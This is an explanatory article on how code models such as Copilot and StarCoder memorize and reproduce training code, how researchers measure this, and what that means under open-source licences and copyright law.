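# Verbatim memorization in code models and the law of innocent copying

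## Code models, open-source licences and what counts as a copy

A code model is a language model trained to write or complete software. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on code models. The training data consists largely of existing programs, many of them open-source, meaning that their authors published them for anyone to use under the conditions of a licence. Code models sometimes reproduce long passages of this data exactly, which researchers call verbatim memorization, and usually omit the author's name and licence. A developer who accepts such a passage has copied someone else's work, perhaps unknowingly, but is generally still liable under copyright law.

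### The Quake function

The best-known example dates from 2 July 2021, three days after GitHub announced Copilot. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, posted a demonstration in which Copilot wrote out a function from Quake III Arena, a 1999 video game by id Software. The function estimates 1/√x, which a 3D game needs many times a second to calculate lighting. It treats the 32 bits that represent a fractional number as a whole number, shifts them one place to the right and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5F3759DF. Treated as a fractional number again, this gives a good first guess. For x = 0.15625 the guess is about 3.4% off, and one round of Newton's method, a standard way of improving an estimate, cuts the error to 0.17%.

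Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code*, recounts that Copilot gave the function in full, including the comments. One of the comments in the original reads "evil floating point bit level hacking". Copilot also added a licence notice that credited a "V. Petkov" and set out much less restrictive terms than version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which id Software had released the game's source code. DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, pointed out that Petkov did not write the function. DeVault is a free-software developer who discloses that his company competes with GitHub.

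The developer therefore saw working code with human-looking comments and a legal notice, but nothing that led back to id Software or the GPL. The false notice is arguably worse than none, since a careful developer who found a bare function might look for its origin, while one who trusted the notice would credit the wrong person and follow the wrong terms. More commonly, the model omits the attribution and licence altogether. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) also cites a matrix-transpose routine that Copilot reproduced with neither.

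Ronacher steered Copilot towards the result. DeVault notes that the prompt used the function's famous name, "fast inverse square root", and the opening characters of its first line. He thinks an unlucky description could produce something similar by accident. That is plausible, but one staged example is not enough to show that it happens.

### How a code model writes

A code model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of code and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The finished model does not hold its training files as files, but it can memorize a passage, meaning that training has raised the probabilities of the passage's tokens enough for the model to reproduce it token by token.

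In use, the model starts from a prompt, which might be a comment, a function name or everything in the open file, and adds a completion. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j / τ)

The number τ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The lower it is, the more probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same completion every time. Random decoding, or sampling, draws a token according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable candidates (top-k sampling).

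The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects how often a model reproduces training text. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first is the one that continues a training file. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If every step of a 100-token passage looked like this, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time, while sampling would reproduce it about once in 1.6 million attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 98.2%, and sampling reproduces the passage about one time in six. When a model has strongly memorized a passage, the token that continues it has an even higher probability at most steps, so sampling will reproduce the passage too.

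### What permissive and copyleft licences require

Code published on a public website remains under copyright, so by default others may not copy it. An open-source licence is the author's standing permission to copy the code on stated conditions. These licences fall into two broad types.

A permissive licence allows almost any reuse, including in closed commercial products, if the copier keeps the notice. The main condition of the MIT licence, a typical example, is that all copies or "substantial portions" of the software include the copyright notice and the permission text. That wording leaves some room for copying small snippets without the notice, but the licence does not define "substantial".

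Copyleft licences add a condition about the copier's own work. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a program based on the licensed code must offer the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available. A company that modifies a GPL program and uses it only in-house has neither duty, because both begin with distribution. In *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, DeVault (writing as sircmpwn, 2021) distinguishes this strong copyleft from weak copyleft licences such as the Mozilla Public License, whose terms apply only to the files that contain the original code.

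Breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can turn permitted copying into infringement, because the permission no longer covers the copy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court reasoned this way about a licence that required attribution. However, a court may read a particular term as a contractual promise, in which case breaking it is a breach of contract rather than copyright infringement.

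The fix for a copied function in a product depends on whether its licence is permissive or copyleft. If the function is under the MIT licence, adding the missing notice makes future copies compliant. If it is under the GPL, the developer must either release the whole program on GPL terms or remove the function, and neither step corrects the copies already shipped. DeVault mentions the fear of a "copyleft surprise", in which a company finds GPL code in its product after release, and he argues that Copilot makes this a constant risk. The Quake case could have led to such a surprise, because the notice on the screen suggested a permissive licence when the code was actually under the GPL.

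### Verbatim, near-verbatim and functional copies

Copies of code come in degrees. Here is a short Python function that averages a list of sensor readings and skips the gaps:

```python
def mean_present(values):
    # skip gaps left by the sensor
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v is not None:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else 0.0
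```

If this function were in the training data and a model printed exactly these lines, the output would be a verbatim copy. A near-verbatim copy might look like this:

```python
def mean_present(readings):
    total = 0
    n = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r is not None:
            total += r
            n += 1
    return total / n if n else 0.0
```

In the copy, the comment is gone and three names have changed. Only one of the eight remaining lines (`total = 0`) still matches the original character for character, but changing the names back would restore the original code. "Near-verbatim" therefore means little without a similarity score, a threshold, and a statement of whether the score compares characters, tokens or the structure under the names. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT, used a similarity score called the fuzzy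 ratio. In one of the study's close matches, ChatGPT had tidied a copyleft program for readability but kept even the messages that the program prints.

A functional copy shares the behaviour and little of the text:

```python
def mean_present(values):
    kept = [v for v in values if v is not None]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else 0.0
```

Any competent programmer might write this list-averaging function without having seen the original. Calling it functional memorization requires further evidence that the model's output depends on that particular training function and not on general skill at averaging lists.

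Software engineers call duplicated pieces of code "code clones" and sort them into four types. These terms are much older than code models.

| Clone type | What differs from the original | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Nothing, or only spacing and comments | The first listing, pasted unchanged |
| Type 2 | Names, constants or data types as well | The second listing |
| Type 3 | Some lines added, removed or altered as well | The second listing with an extra line that rounds the result |
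| Type 4 | The text; only the behaviour is the same | The third listing |

Studies of memorization often count only Type 1 clones because these are the hardest to attribute to anything but copying. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was stricter still. It required comments and spacing to match too, and counted only clones of at least six lines, the default of the detection tool it used. Only the first of the three listings above would meet this test. Such counts therefore underestimate copying in the wider sense.

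Real output can be hard to classify. Hanmongkolchai asked StarCoder2, a code model with 16 billion parameters, for a fast inverse square root in C. The result had Quake's constant and the same sequence of steps, with different names and no comments, and he judged it similar to Quake's code. It is even closer to a version that Chris Lomont printed in a 2003 paper on the algorithm, apart from a new function name and the missing comments, so either version could reasonably be identified as the original. Hanmongkolchai then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, write out the steps as English instructions, and gave StarCoder2 only those. The new code still had the constant but used a different C mechanism to read the bits. It could reasonably be called a Type 3 or a Type 4 clone.

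### Emitting, emitting in normal use, and infringing

People arguing about Copilot tend to mix up three questions: whether a model can output a passage, whether it does so in normal use, and whether the result infringes copyright. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

In Yang and colleagues' formal definition, a model has memorized a string if the string occurs in the training data and some prompt makes the model produce it, whether or not anyone would ever type that prompt. The Stanford AI Lab describes a more specific test, which uses a prefix prompt, as the most widely adopted. The tester gives the model the first K tokens of a training passage, lets it generate the next L tokens, usually by greedy decoding, and checks whether they match the training data. Extraction experiments run tests like these in bulk.

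A match is still weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. The Stanford researchers gave Pythia 6.9B, an openly available language model, the start of a list of medical abbreviations, and it continued the list exactly as in a document that occurred only once in its training data. A copy of the model saved before training reached that document gave the same continuation, because the list was predictable. Code is also full of predictable sequences, such as import lines, loops and error handling, so a careful study compares the model with a reference model that never trained on the code in question.

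Ronacher's demonstration shows that copying can happen for one function, but it doesn't measure how often working developers receive copied code. GitHub (2021) collected 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work. Of these, 473, or about one in 960, matched training code, according to TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright*, a post on a technology-law blog. The 2025 study of ChatGPT estimated that 3.35% of outputs might violate a copyleft licence in the worst case, and found that adding context to the request made similar code more likely. The ChatGPT rate is about thirty times the GitHub rate, but this does not show that ChatGPT copies more. GitHub sampled everyday work, while the ChatGPT researchers wrote prompts to explore the risk and scored similarity to copyleft code.

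Neither kind of experiment can settle whether code infringes, which is a legal question. TechnoLlama doubted in 2021 that Copilot's output would usually infringe, because the law requires substantial reproduction and very common code may not come from the training data at all. An example from Yang and colleagues supports the second point. They illustrate the licensing risk with a function that CodeParrot, a Python model, copied exactly from a project under the permissive Apache licence. But the function looks like the standard output of Thrift, a code generator, and a great many projects contain near-identical copies. An infringement claim over it would be weak, even though it passes the strictest test for verbatim copying. Code that fails such a test can still infringe, since copyright has no six-line rule and a copy with changed names can infringe. Liability for infringement is strict,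 meaning that it does not depend on knowledge or intent, so a developer's ignorance is no defence.

Greg Walsh devised the constant in the Quake function at Ardent Computer in the late 1980s, and it passed through several hands before it reached id Software's game. Copyright does not protect a method of calculation in any case. At most, id Software could claim the particular way the function is written, including its names and comments, and Copilot reproduced those as well.

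## How memorized code is extracted and what makes it more likely

Many programmers have reused the famous Quake function, so Copilot's training data probably held many copies. Repetition in training data is the best-documented cause of verbatim memorization, and the way training works explains the effect.

### Why repeated passages come back word for word

At each step of training, the software computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the real next token. The penalty is 1.39 at a probability of 25% and 0.11 at 90%. The software then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. One shift has little effect, and the shifts for other passages may cancel it out. But a passage that occurs in hundreds of files shifts the parameters the same way hundreds of times, until the model gives the real next token the highest probability at almost every position in the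 passage.

Repetition in the training data matters most for arbitrary tokens, such as the constant 0x5F3759DF, a person's name or the wording of a joke in a comment, because a model can learn to predict them only from copies of the passage. It matters little for predictable tokens, such as a closing bracket.

Small increases in per-token probability compound over a passage. If training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 90% to 99%, the chance of sampling the whole passage rises from about 0.5% to 61%.

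### Any prompt, or the true prefix

Yang and colleagues define a model f as having memorized a training string s if s appears in the output f(p) for at least one prompt p. They add that s should be long, since a line such as `a = 1` is common in code.

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the prompt must be the k tokens directly before a string s in the training data, and the model must output s under greedy decoding. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

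The same function can count as memorized under one definition but not the other. A developer who types a request in English doesn't supply a file's true prefix, so a true-prefix test can miss copies that ordinary requests would produce. The test can also find copies that ordinary requests would not, since few developers have the preceding 50 tokens of a stranger's file on the screen.

Taken literally, the any-prompt definition is too broad, because a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it will "extract" almost anything. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an openly released chat model, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. They also tested a subtler method, which searches for a short, odd-looking prompt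 that makes the model output a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training ended. The model cannot have memorized that remark, so success with the Gretzky line does not by itself show that the model memorized that line.

### Twenty thousand outputs from CodeParrot

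Extraction experiments follow these two definitions. In an untargeted experiment, researchers let the model write freely and then search the training data for matches. In a targeted experiment, they choose passages from the training data and prompt the model with the true prefix of each.

Yang and colleagues ran a large untargeted experiment in 2023. They chose CodeParrot, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because its training data was public and, at about 50 GB, small enough to search in full. With each of four prompting methods they generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens:

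- **No prompt.** The model receives only the special token that marks the start of a text.
- **Falling temperature.** The model again starts from nothing, but the temperature begins at 20 and drops by 1 with each token until it reaches 1, so that the openings vary more.
- **Function headers.** The model receives the first line of a function from a file outside its training data and completes it.
- **Two steps.** The model receives the snippet that it reproduced most often without a prompt, and continues from there.

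The 20,000 outputs generated without a prompt contained 40,125 different snippets of at least six lines that matched the training data exactly. On average, about 57% of CodeParrot's outputs contained such a snippet. To see what the model had memorized, Yang and colleagues sorted 381 snippets from each method into categories by hand, and a snippet could belong to several.

| Method | Licence or copyright text | Any documentation | Any code logic | Import statements | Method calls | Exception handling |
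|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 216 | 277 | 239 | 129 | 25 | 9 |
| Falling temperature | 288 | 333 | 100 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Function headers | 222 | 315 | 304 | 112 | 60 | 32 |
| Two steps | 150 | 247 | 330 | 211 | 30 | 11 |

Licence text appears in 57% of the no-prompt sample. Code files usually begin with it, and thousands of files share the same wording, so a model given no prompt tends to start there. Code logic appears in 63%, although this category includes import lines, which are short, standard and of little value. Of the four kinds of prompt, function headers are the closest to how developers use an assistant. They produced more than twice as many method calls as the empty prompt, and more than three times as much exception handling.

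Even a model that is good at licence text usually leaves the licence off a function it copies, because it can memorize a licence header without linking it to the code that stood below it. In the Quake case, Copilot produced a fluent licence notice that belonged to someone else.

The count of 40,125 depends on how many outputs the researchers generated, so it does not measure how much CodeParrot has memorized. When they generated 10 million outputs, they found over 8 million different snippets, though the number of new snippets per output fell from two to less than one. But some of the matches are hard to explain except by memorization. The 20,000 outputs contained 914 email addresses and 25 secret keys that also occur in the training data, and a model cannot produce a matching key by chance.

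Yang and colleagues then checked two larger models in practical use: InCoder, which Meta used internally, and StarCoder, which was available as an extension for code editors. They could not search either model's training data, so they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, to guess which outputs were copies. Ranking outputs by low perplexity alone brought up almost only licences. Comparing the perplexity of a large and a small model worked better, because text that is predictable only under the large model is more likely to have been memorized by it. They generated 20,000 outputs from each model, ranked them this way, and searched GitHub by hand for code from the top 100.

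Of 100 outputs from each model, 81 of InCoder's and 75 of StarCoder's matched code on GitHub. Of these matches, 73 from InCoder and 49 from StarCoder contained code logic. The ranking picked the outputs most likely to be copies, so these rates do not apply to ordinary output. A match on GitHub also does not prove that the file was in the training data. One StarCoder output is better evidence of copying from the training data, because it matched a GitHub file except for a dummy email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced the email addresses in their training data, so the model had almost certainly copied from their edited version.

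### Prompting with the true prefix

For a targeted experiment in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) collected Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and cut random 150-token passages from them. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Python model, and kept only passages whose last 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then drew 1,000 of these at random. The test was harder than this selection step because each model received only the middle 50 tokens and had to produce the last 50.

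The largest model tested, CodeGen-16B-Mono, reproduced 47.1% of the passages. Every passage had many copies on GitHub, and a related model had already reproduced it from a longer prompt. The figure therefore measures only how often the model reproduces the most strongly memorized passages from a shorter prompt. It is not the share of its training data that the model can recite, though people sometimes quote it that way.

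Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained mainly on ordinary text. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 72.8% of the passages it was tested on, and they concluded that code models memorize at a lower rate than natural-language models. The comparison is loose because only the natural-language test ensured that each prefix had a single continuation in the training data. In the code test, a model that continued a prefix with text from a different real file scored a miss. The researchers also did not know exactly which files each code model had trained on.

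Salerno and colleagues tested the versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, whose training data they knew. They took 1,000 Java passages that each appeared more than three times in that data. Given a 100-token prefix, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 45.5% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller set of files. They used 20,000 Java files under strong copyleft licences, which StarCoder2's developers had left out of the original training, so they could test each model on the same passages before and after it was trained on them.

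### What makes a copy more likely

The fine-tuning experiment shows the effect of repetition most clearly, because Salerno and colleagues could count how often each passage occurred. The table gives the share of passages that the models reproduced exactly from a 100-token prefix after three rounds of fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point gains over the same model before fine-tuning.

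| Times the passage occurs in the fine-tuning data | StarCoder2, 3 billion | StarCoder2, 15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 4.9% (+2.5) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| Twice | 23.7% (+17.2) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| Three times | 45.1% (+32.9) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than three times | 63.1% (+36.8) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

A second copy raised the gain about fivefold for the larger model and almost sevenfold for the smaller one. Snippets that occurred more often in CodeParrot's training data also tended to appear more often in its outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. CodeParrot's developers had already removed exact duplicate files, so the remaining repetition was of passages shared between different files. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on 25 new Python repositories and also found that frequent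 snippets were much more likely to be copied.

Larger models usually memorize more. CodeParrot produced 40,125 memorized snippets, while a version with 110 million parameters produced 23,574 under the same conditions. In the CodeGen-Mono family, the share of reproduced passages rose from 10.1% at 350 million parameters to 47.1% at 16 billion. But Salerno and colleagues concluded that smaller models are more vulnerable when it comes to fine-tuning data. Their figures support this only for passages that occur more than three times, most likely because both models are close to their limit on heavily repeated passages and the larger one started from a higher base. In every other row of their table, the larger model gained more.

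A longer prefix also helps, since it narrows down which passage the model is continuing. For the fine-tuned 15-billion-parameter model, extending the prefix from 100 to 250 tokens raised the rate on the most repeated passages from 61.0% to 88.8%. Part of this rise comes from better guessing, because the rate on the same passages also rose before fine-tuning, from about 30% to about 41%. The other 16 percentage points come from passages the model had memorized but did not reproduce from the shorter prefix.

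Generation settings have a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues found that increasing output length from 256 to 1,024 tokens raised CodeParrot's total of memorized snippets from 26,420 to 61,787. That is fewer per token, so a long completion is riskier than a short one mainly because it contains more code. The number of different snippets peaked when the model could choose from ten candidate tokens at each step. With five, it kept repeating the same snippets, and with 20 or 40 it strayed from the training text more often.

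The type of content strongly affects how often models reproduce it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted their passages by type and found that CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced 69% of the dictionaries (lists of names paired with values) but only 44% of the ordinary code logic. The smallest model reproduced 38% and 6%, respectively. StarCoder2 also reproduced dictionaries and licences most often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models memorize dictionaries because they contain little pattern to learn. Catal and colleagues, however, found that simple snippets, which compress well, were more likely to be memorized than complex ones. The results may not conflict, since the dictionaries in the earlier study had at least five copies each, and repetition can make complex text easier to memorize. Catal and colleagues also found that licences were the most memorized type, but only about 21 of their 3,000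 test snippets (0.7%) were licences, which is weak evidence for a ranking.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce less of what it memorized earlier. Given a 250-token prefix, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model reproduced 54.9% of the original training passages before fine-tuning and 23.5% after it. The drop was largest for licences, where the share reproduced by the 3-billion-parameter model with a 100-token prefix fell from 69% to 6%. For dictionaries, it fell from 76% to 19%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code may therefore see fewer copies of other people's code, but the model can also copy the fine-tuning files, especially code that occurs in several of them.

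### Memory or predictable code

Salerno and colleagues chose fine-tuning files that StarCoder2 had not trained on, but the 15-billion-parameter model already reproduced 30% of the most repeated passages before fine-tuning. Most of these early matches were probably licences, which appear word for word in many files. When the researchers sorted such matches for the 3-billion-parameter model, 107 of 120 were licence text. An experimenter who tested the model only after fine-tuning would have counted all the early matches as memorized from the new files.

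Cooper and colleagues measured this effect for ordinary text by testing OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable entries written after that data was collected. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copies would be expected by chance. They propose first measuring the probability a model assigns to comparable unseen passages, and calling a training passage memorized only if its probability is clearly higher.

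This makes it possible to detect memorized passages that nobody could extract. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, on 50-token passages from books, a passage sometimes counted as memorized even when the model's probability of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is an average of about 29% per token, far higher than for unseen text, but the whole passage is still far too improbable for sampling ever to produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable" for passages that a model has memorized and will almost certainly output within a realistic number of attempts. Only extractable passages matter to a developer worried about accidental copying.

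Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, apply the same idea to code with a reference model. Ideally this would be a model trained on identical data minus one function, but training such a model for every function would be far too expensive. They used open models whose developers had published a version from before a late stage of training and a version from after it. The later version is the target model and the earlier one is the reference model:

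- **OLMo-3**, at 32 and 7 billion parameters, before and after a stage of training on selected data. The code came from CraneCode, a collection of rewritten Python, and Stack-Edu, which covers Python, Java, C, Rust and Go.
- **StarCoder**, at 15 billion parameters, before and after about two extra passes through its Python data.
- **CrystalCoder**, at 7 billion parameters, before and after its final stage of training on Python.

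The target and reference models each received up to 250 tokens of the code before a function, along with the function's header, but not the description that programmers often put under the header. They then wrote the function by greedy decoding. Meeus and colleagues scored how similar the text was with BLEU, which counts shared runs of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated 0.75 or more as a near-verbatim copy. A function counted as memorized only if the target model reached the threshold and the reference model did not. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, because the reference model stands for what would have happened without the training.

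On 5,000 Python functions from CraneCode, the larger OLMo-3 model produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6%, and the reference model produced near-verbatim copies of 1.2%. Only 0.5% passed the counterfactual test, so a raw match rate would have overstated the effect of the late training roughly threefold. Some of the reference model's matches are boilerplate that any good model would write. Others may be copies of similar code from its earlier training, since CraneCode is reworked from code that was already public. The test therefore measures what one stage of training added, and the total amount of memorized code could be higher. Across all the models and languages, between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions passed.

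When no earlier version of a model exists, researchers can test for memorization by changing the prompt. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small changes that a human reader would ignore and measured how sharply the model's answers got worse. A memorized answer should fail as soon as the prompt no longer matches, while a skill should degrade gradually. Of the eight code models tested, StarCoder was the most sensitive on the APPS programming problems, with a score of up to 0.8, and its training data did include APPS. But Djiré and colleagues admit that a model can also be sensitive because it understands a task poorly, so the method is less conclusive than comparison with a reference model. Commercial models are harder still to assess, because their developers publish neither the training data nor early versions. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had coding agents rebuild existing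 open-source projects from a specification, counted the 12-token runs their code shared with the originals, and found the strongest signs of memorization in three recent Claude models.

### Copies that text matching misses

Meeus and colleagues designed their study mainly to find functional memorization. A function x counts as functionally memorized if three conditions hold:

1. The target model's version behaves like x.
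2. Its text is not similar to x, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. The reference model's version does not behave like x.

To compare behaviour, they ran the code. For each function, a coding agent, Claude Code, prepared ten different inputs, set up whatever the function needed, such as files or stand-ins for outside services, and ran the original and both models' versions. It recorded everything that a caller could observe, including return values, errors, printed text and changes to stored data. The functional similarity is the share of inputs on which the results agree:

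SIM(x, x*) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)]

Here x* is the model's version, Iₖ is the k-th input, N is the number of inputs, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the results match and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 0.8. A result also needed at least eight inputs on which the original ran without error, at least two different outcomes, and inputs that ran at least 80% of the function's lines. The agent reached a usable result for about 90% of functions. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote the inputs and the missing setup code but could not work step by step, did so for 12.8%.

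One example begins with only a function header, `calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float`. In the training data, the function gives sales commissions for three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Plovdiv the rate is 5.5% on sales up to 500, 8% up to 1,000, 12% up to 10,000 and 14.5% above that. The original stores each rate with its limit and loops through the pairs. The target model's version stores only the rates, in a list per city, and chooses between them with `if` statements. The BLEU score was 0.26, far too low for a text search to find the match, but the similarity on the ten inputs was 0.8, exactly the threshold. The original stops with an error when the city is unknown, while the new version can return zero, and the threshold is meant to allow such differences. The reference model produced flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston,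 and scored 0.

Nothing in the header points to Bulgaria, so the model must have learned the rates from its training data, though not necessarily from this one function. Meeus and colleagues searched that data for the function's closest relatives and found the same logic written in many different ways, which looks more like a popular programming exercise than one company's confidential pay scheme. This also fits their finding that functional and textual memorization have different causes. Functions whose behaviour the model reproduced without copying the text had on average 83 relatives with similar meaning but different text, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it copied textually had about five near-identical relatives, against 0.2. Removing near-identical files would therefore do little to prevent functional copies.

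Across all the models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met the three conditions. The larger OLMo-3 model reached 3.4% on Rust and C and about half that on Java and Go. The smaller one ranged from 0.7% to 2.8%, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder from 0.3% to 0.5%. For the larger OLMo-3 model, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that text matching flagged did not behave like the original. In one, the model copied a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but put a variable where the original had a secret key. The new code gave different results on every input, so it scored 0 on the execution test. That copy might matter more to a court than the Plovdiv rates, because it reproduces the original's wording.

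Running code takes about two minutes per Python function, which is slow for a large audit, so Meeus and colleagues also tried asking a language model to judge whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge identified 68% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Because only about 2% of the functions were true cases, roughly four in ten of the functions it flagged would be false positives.

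### What the choice of functions does to the rates

These percentages describe a selected group of functions. To find code whose owner would mind if it were extracted, Meeus and colleagues took functions of 10 to 50 lines and had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, keep only those with logic that seemed specific to a real product or company. They told the model to reject textbook algorithms, homework, tutorial code and standard routines. Only 7% to 10% passed.

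The filter removes much of the code that any competent model would write unaided, so a match is stronger evidence of memorization. Because of the filter, the 3.4% is not a share of all code or the chance that a given completion is a copy. The rejected functions include the most widely repeated code, which a model is most likely to memorize, but also code on which the reference model would match just as often. It is therefore unclear whether the counterfactual rate for all functions would be higher or lower.

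The filter also let some ordinary code through. The published examples include the Bulgarian commissions, a price calculator with four payment methods, and a simulation of dust spreading over a grid, which reads like a programming contest puzzle. If many of the memorized functions are like these, the study shows that models memorize common exercises very well, but it provides less evidence about whether they leak trade secrets.

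The reference model is not a perfect control either, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The late stage of training covered far more than the functions under test, so it may have made the target model better at programming in general, and some of the matches may reflect skill rather than memorization. Withholding the description of each function reduces this problem, because even a skilled programmer could not work out the commission rate in Plovdiv from a header. Skill could still explain matches for functions whose names and inputs reveal most of what they do.

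## How often coding assistants reproduce existing code

Extraction experiments show what a model can output when researchers choose the prompt. Measuring how often assistants reproduce existing code during developers' ordinary work is harder, because the companies that run them hold most of the records. Published rates range from about 0.1% to almost 20%, and they depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a match.

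### GitHub's trial with its own staff

GitHub's 2021 staff trial of Copilot had the most natural prompts, since they came from people doing their jobs. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, analysed the trial's 453,780 Python suggestions. These covered 396 "user weeks" (weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python), averaging about 1,150 suggestions per person per week.

Ziegler searched the suggestions for sequences of "words" that also appeared in Copilot's training data. The search treated every bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignored spaces and line breaks. A match needed at least 60 words, about six average lines. Code that the developer had already typed counted towards the 60, so a short suggestion could count as a match by completing a longer passage.

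The search found 473 matches, or 0.10% of the suggestions. Many were near-repeats that Copilot offered after the developer typed another line, and removing them left 185. Ziegler set aside 144 as long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that almost everyone writes the same way. The remaining 41 had some specific overlap with existing code, and he called them recitations. That is one recitation for every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

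The 41 recitations make up 0.009% of the suggestions, but developers saw more than that because Ziegler had removed the repeats. He estimated that about 17% of all the matches were recitations, which implies about 80 suggestions, or 0.018%. The sorting was partly a matter of judgement, and GitHub has a commercial interest in a low number, but it published the matching passages, so others can sort them again.

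All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten different training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested the text of the GPL in an empty file, and that text had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Another recitation came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which people had uploaded in several variations. These findings fit the laboratory evidence on repetition. Repetition doesn't show that the code was free to use, because a passage in hundreds of files may be a GPL function that hundreds of people have copied.

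Recitations also clustered near the beginning of files, where Copilot had little context. Matches were much rarer deep inside existing files, where developers spend most of their time. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file had some minimum content before suggesting code, so some of the recitations in the trial would no longer appear.

### Where "about 1%" comes from

GitHub's later figure is ten times higher. In its advice to Copilot users, GitHub cites "our research" for an estimate that about 1% of suggestions match public code. The passage names no study and gives no sample size, date or programming language, so outsiders can't check the estimate as they can check Ziegler's. GitHub's documentation page *code referencing* gives the typical rate as "less than one percent". The programmers who sued over Copilot in *Doe v. GitHub* also relied on a figure of about 1%, according to the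 *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025), and the trial judge at first accepted it as enough to allege a substantial risk that Copilot would output their code.

The difference in required match length probably explains little of the gap. GitHub's later rule ignores spaces and compares about 150 characters. The nine-line averaging function shown earlier has 135 characters without spaces, and 48 words by Ziegler's count, so neither rule would flag even a perfect copy of it. At the same ratio of characters to words, 150 characters is about 53 words, which is only slightly easier to reach than Ziegler's 60. Both rules also count the code around the suggestion, as GitHub (2023) explained when it announced a feature for showing matches.

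Other differences probably matter more. Ziegler compared suggestions with Copilot's training data, while the later figure comes from an index of all public code on GitHub, which presumably contains more. He also looked only at Python, and at professionals who mostly worked on existing projects. According to GitHub's advice to users, matches are far more common when someone starts a new project or file, and almost absent when existing code provides context. Students and hobbyists start many small files, so the average across all users could be higher than in the staff trial even if the model were identical. The two figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributes.

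### What the rates imply for 10,000 suggestions

If accepted suggestions match existing code as often as all the suggestions Copilot shows, a team that accepts 10,000 of them would get about ten matches at Ziegler's rate, and he would have classed about two of those as recitations. At GitHub's later rate, the team would get about 100 matches. About 17 of those would be recitations if the share stayed at 17%, but the share could be lower because a broader index may also bring in more trivial matches.

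Both figures describe suggestions shown, not suggestions accepted, so the assumption about acceptance may be wrong. A developer might accept a complete, familiar-looking routine more readily than a half-finished line, and would probably reject a GPL header in an empty file.

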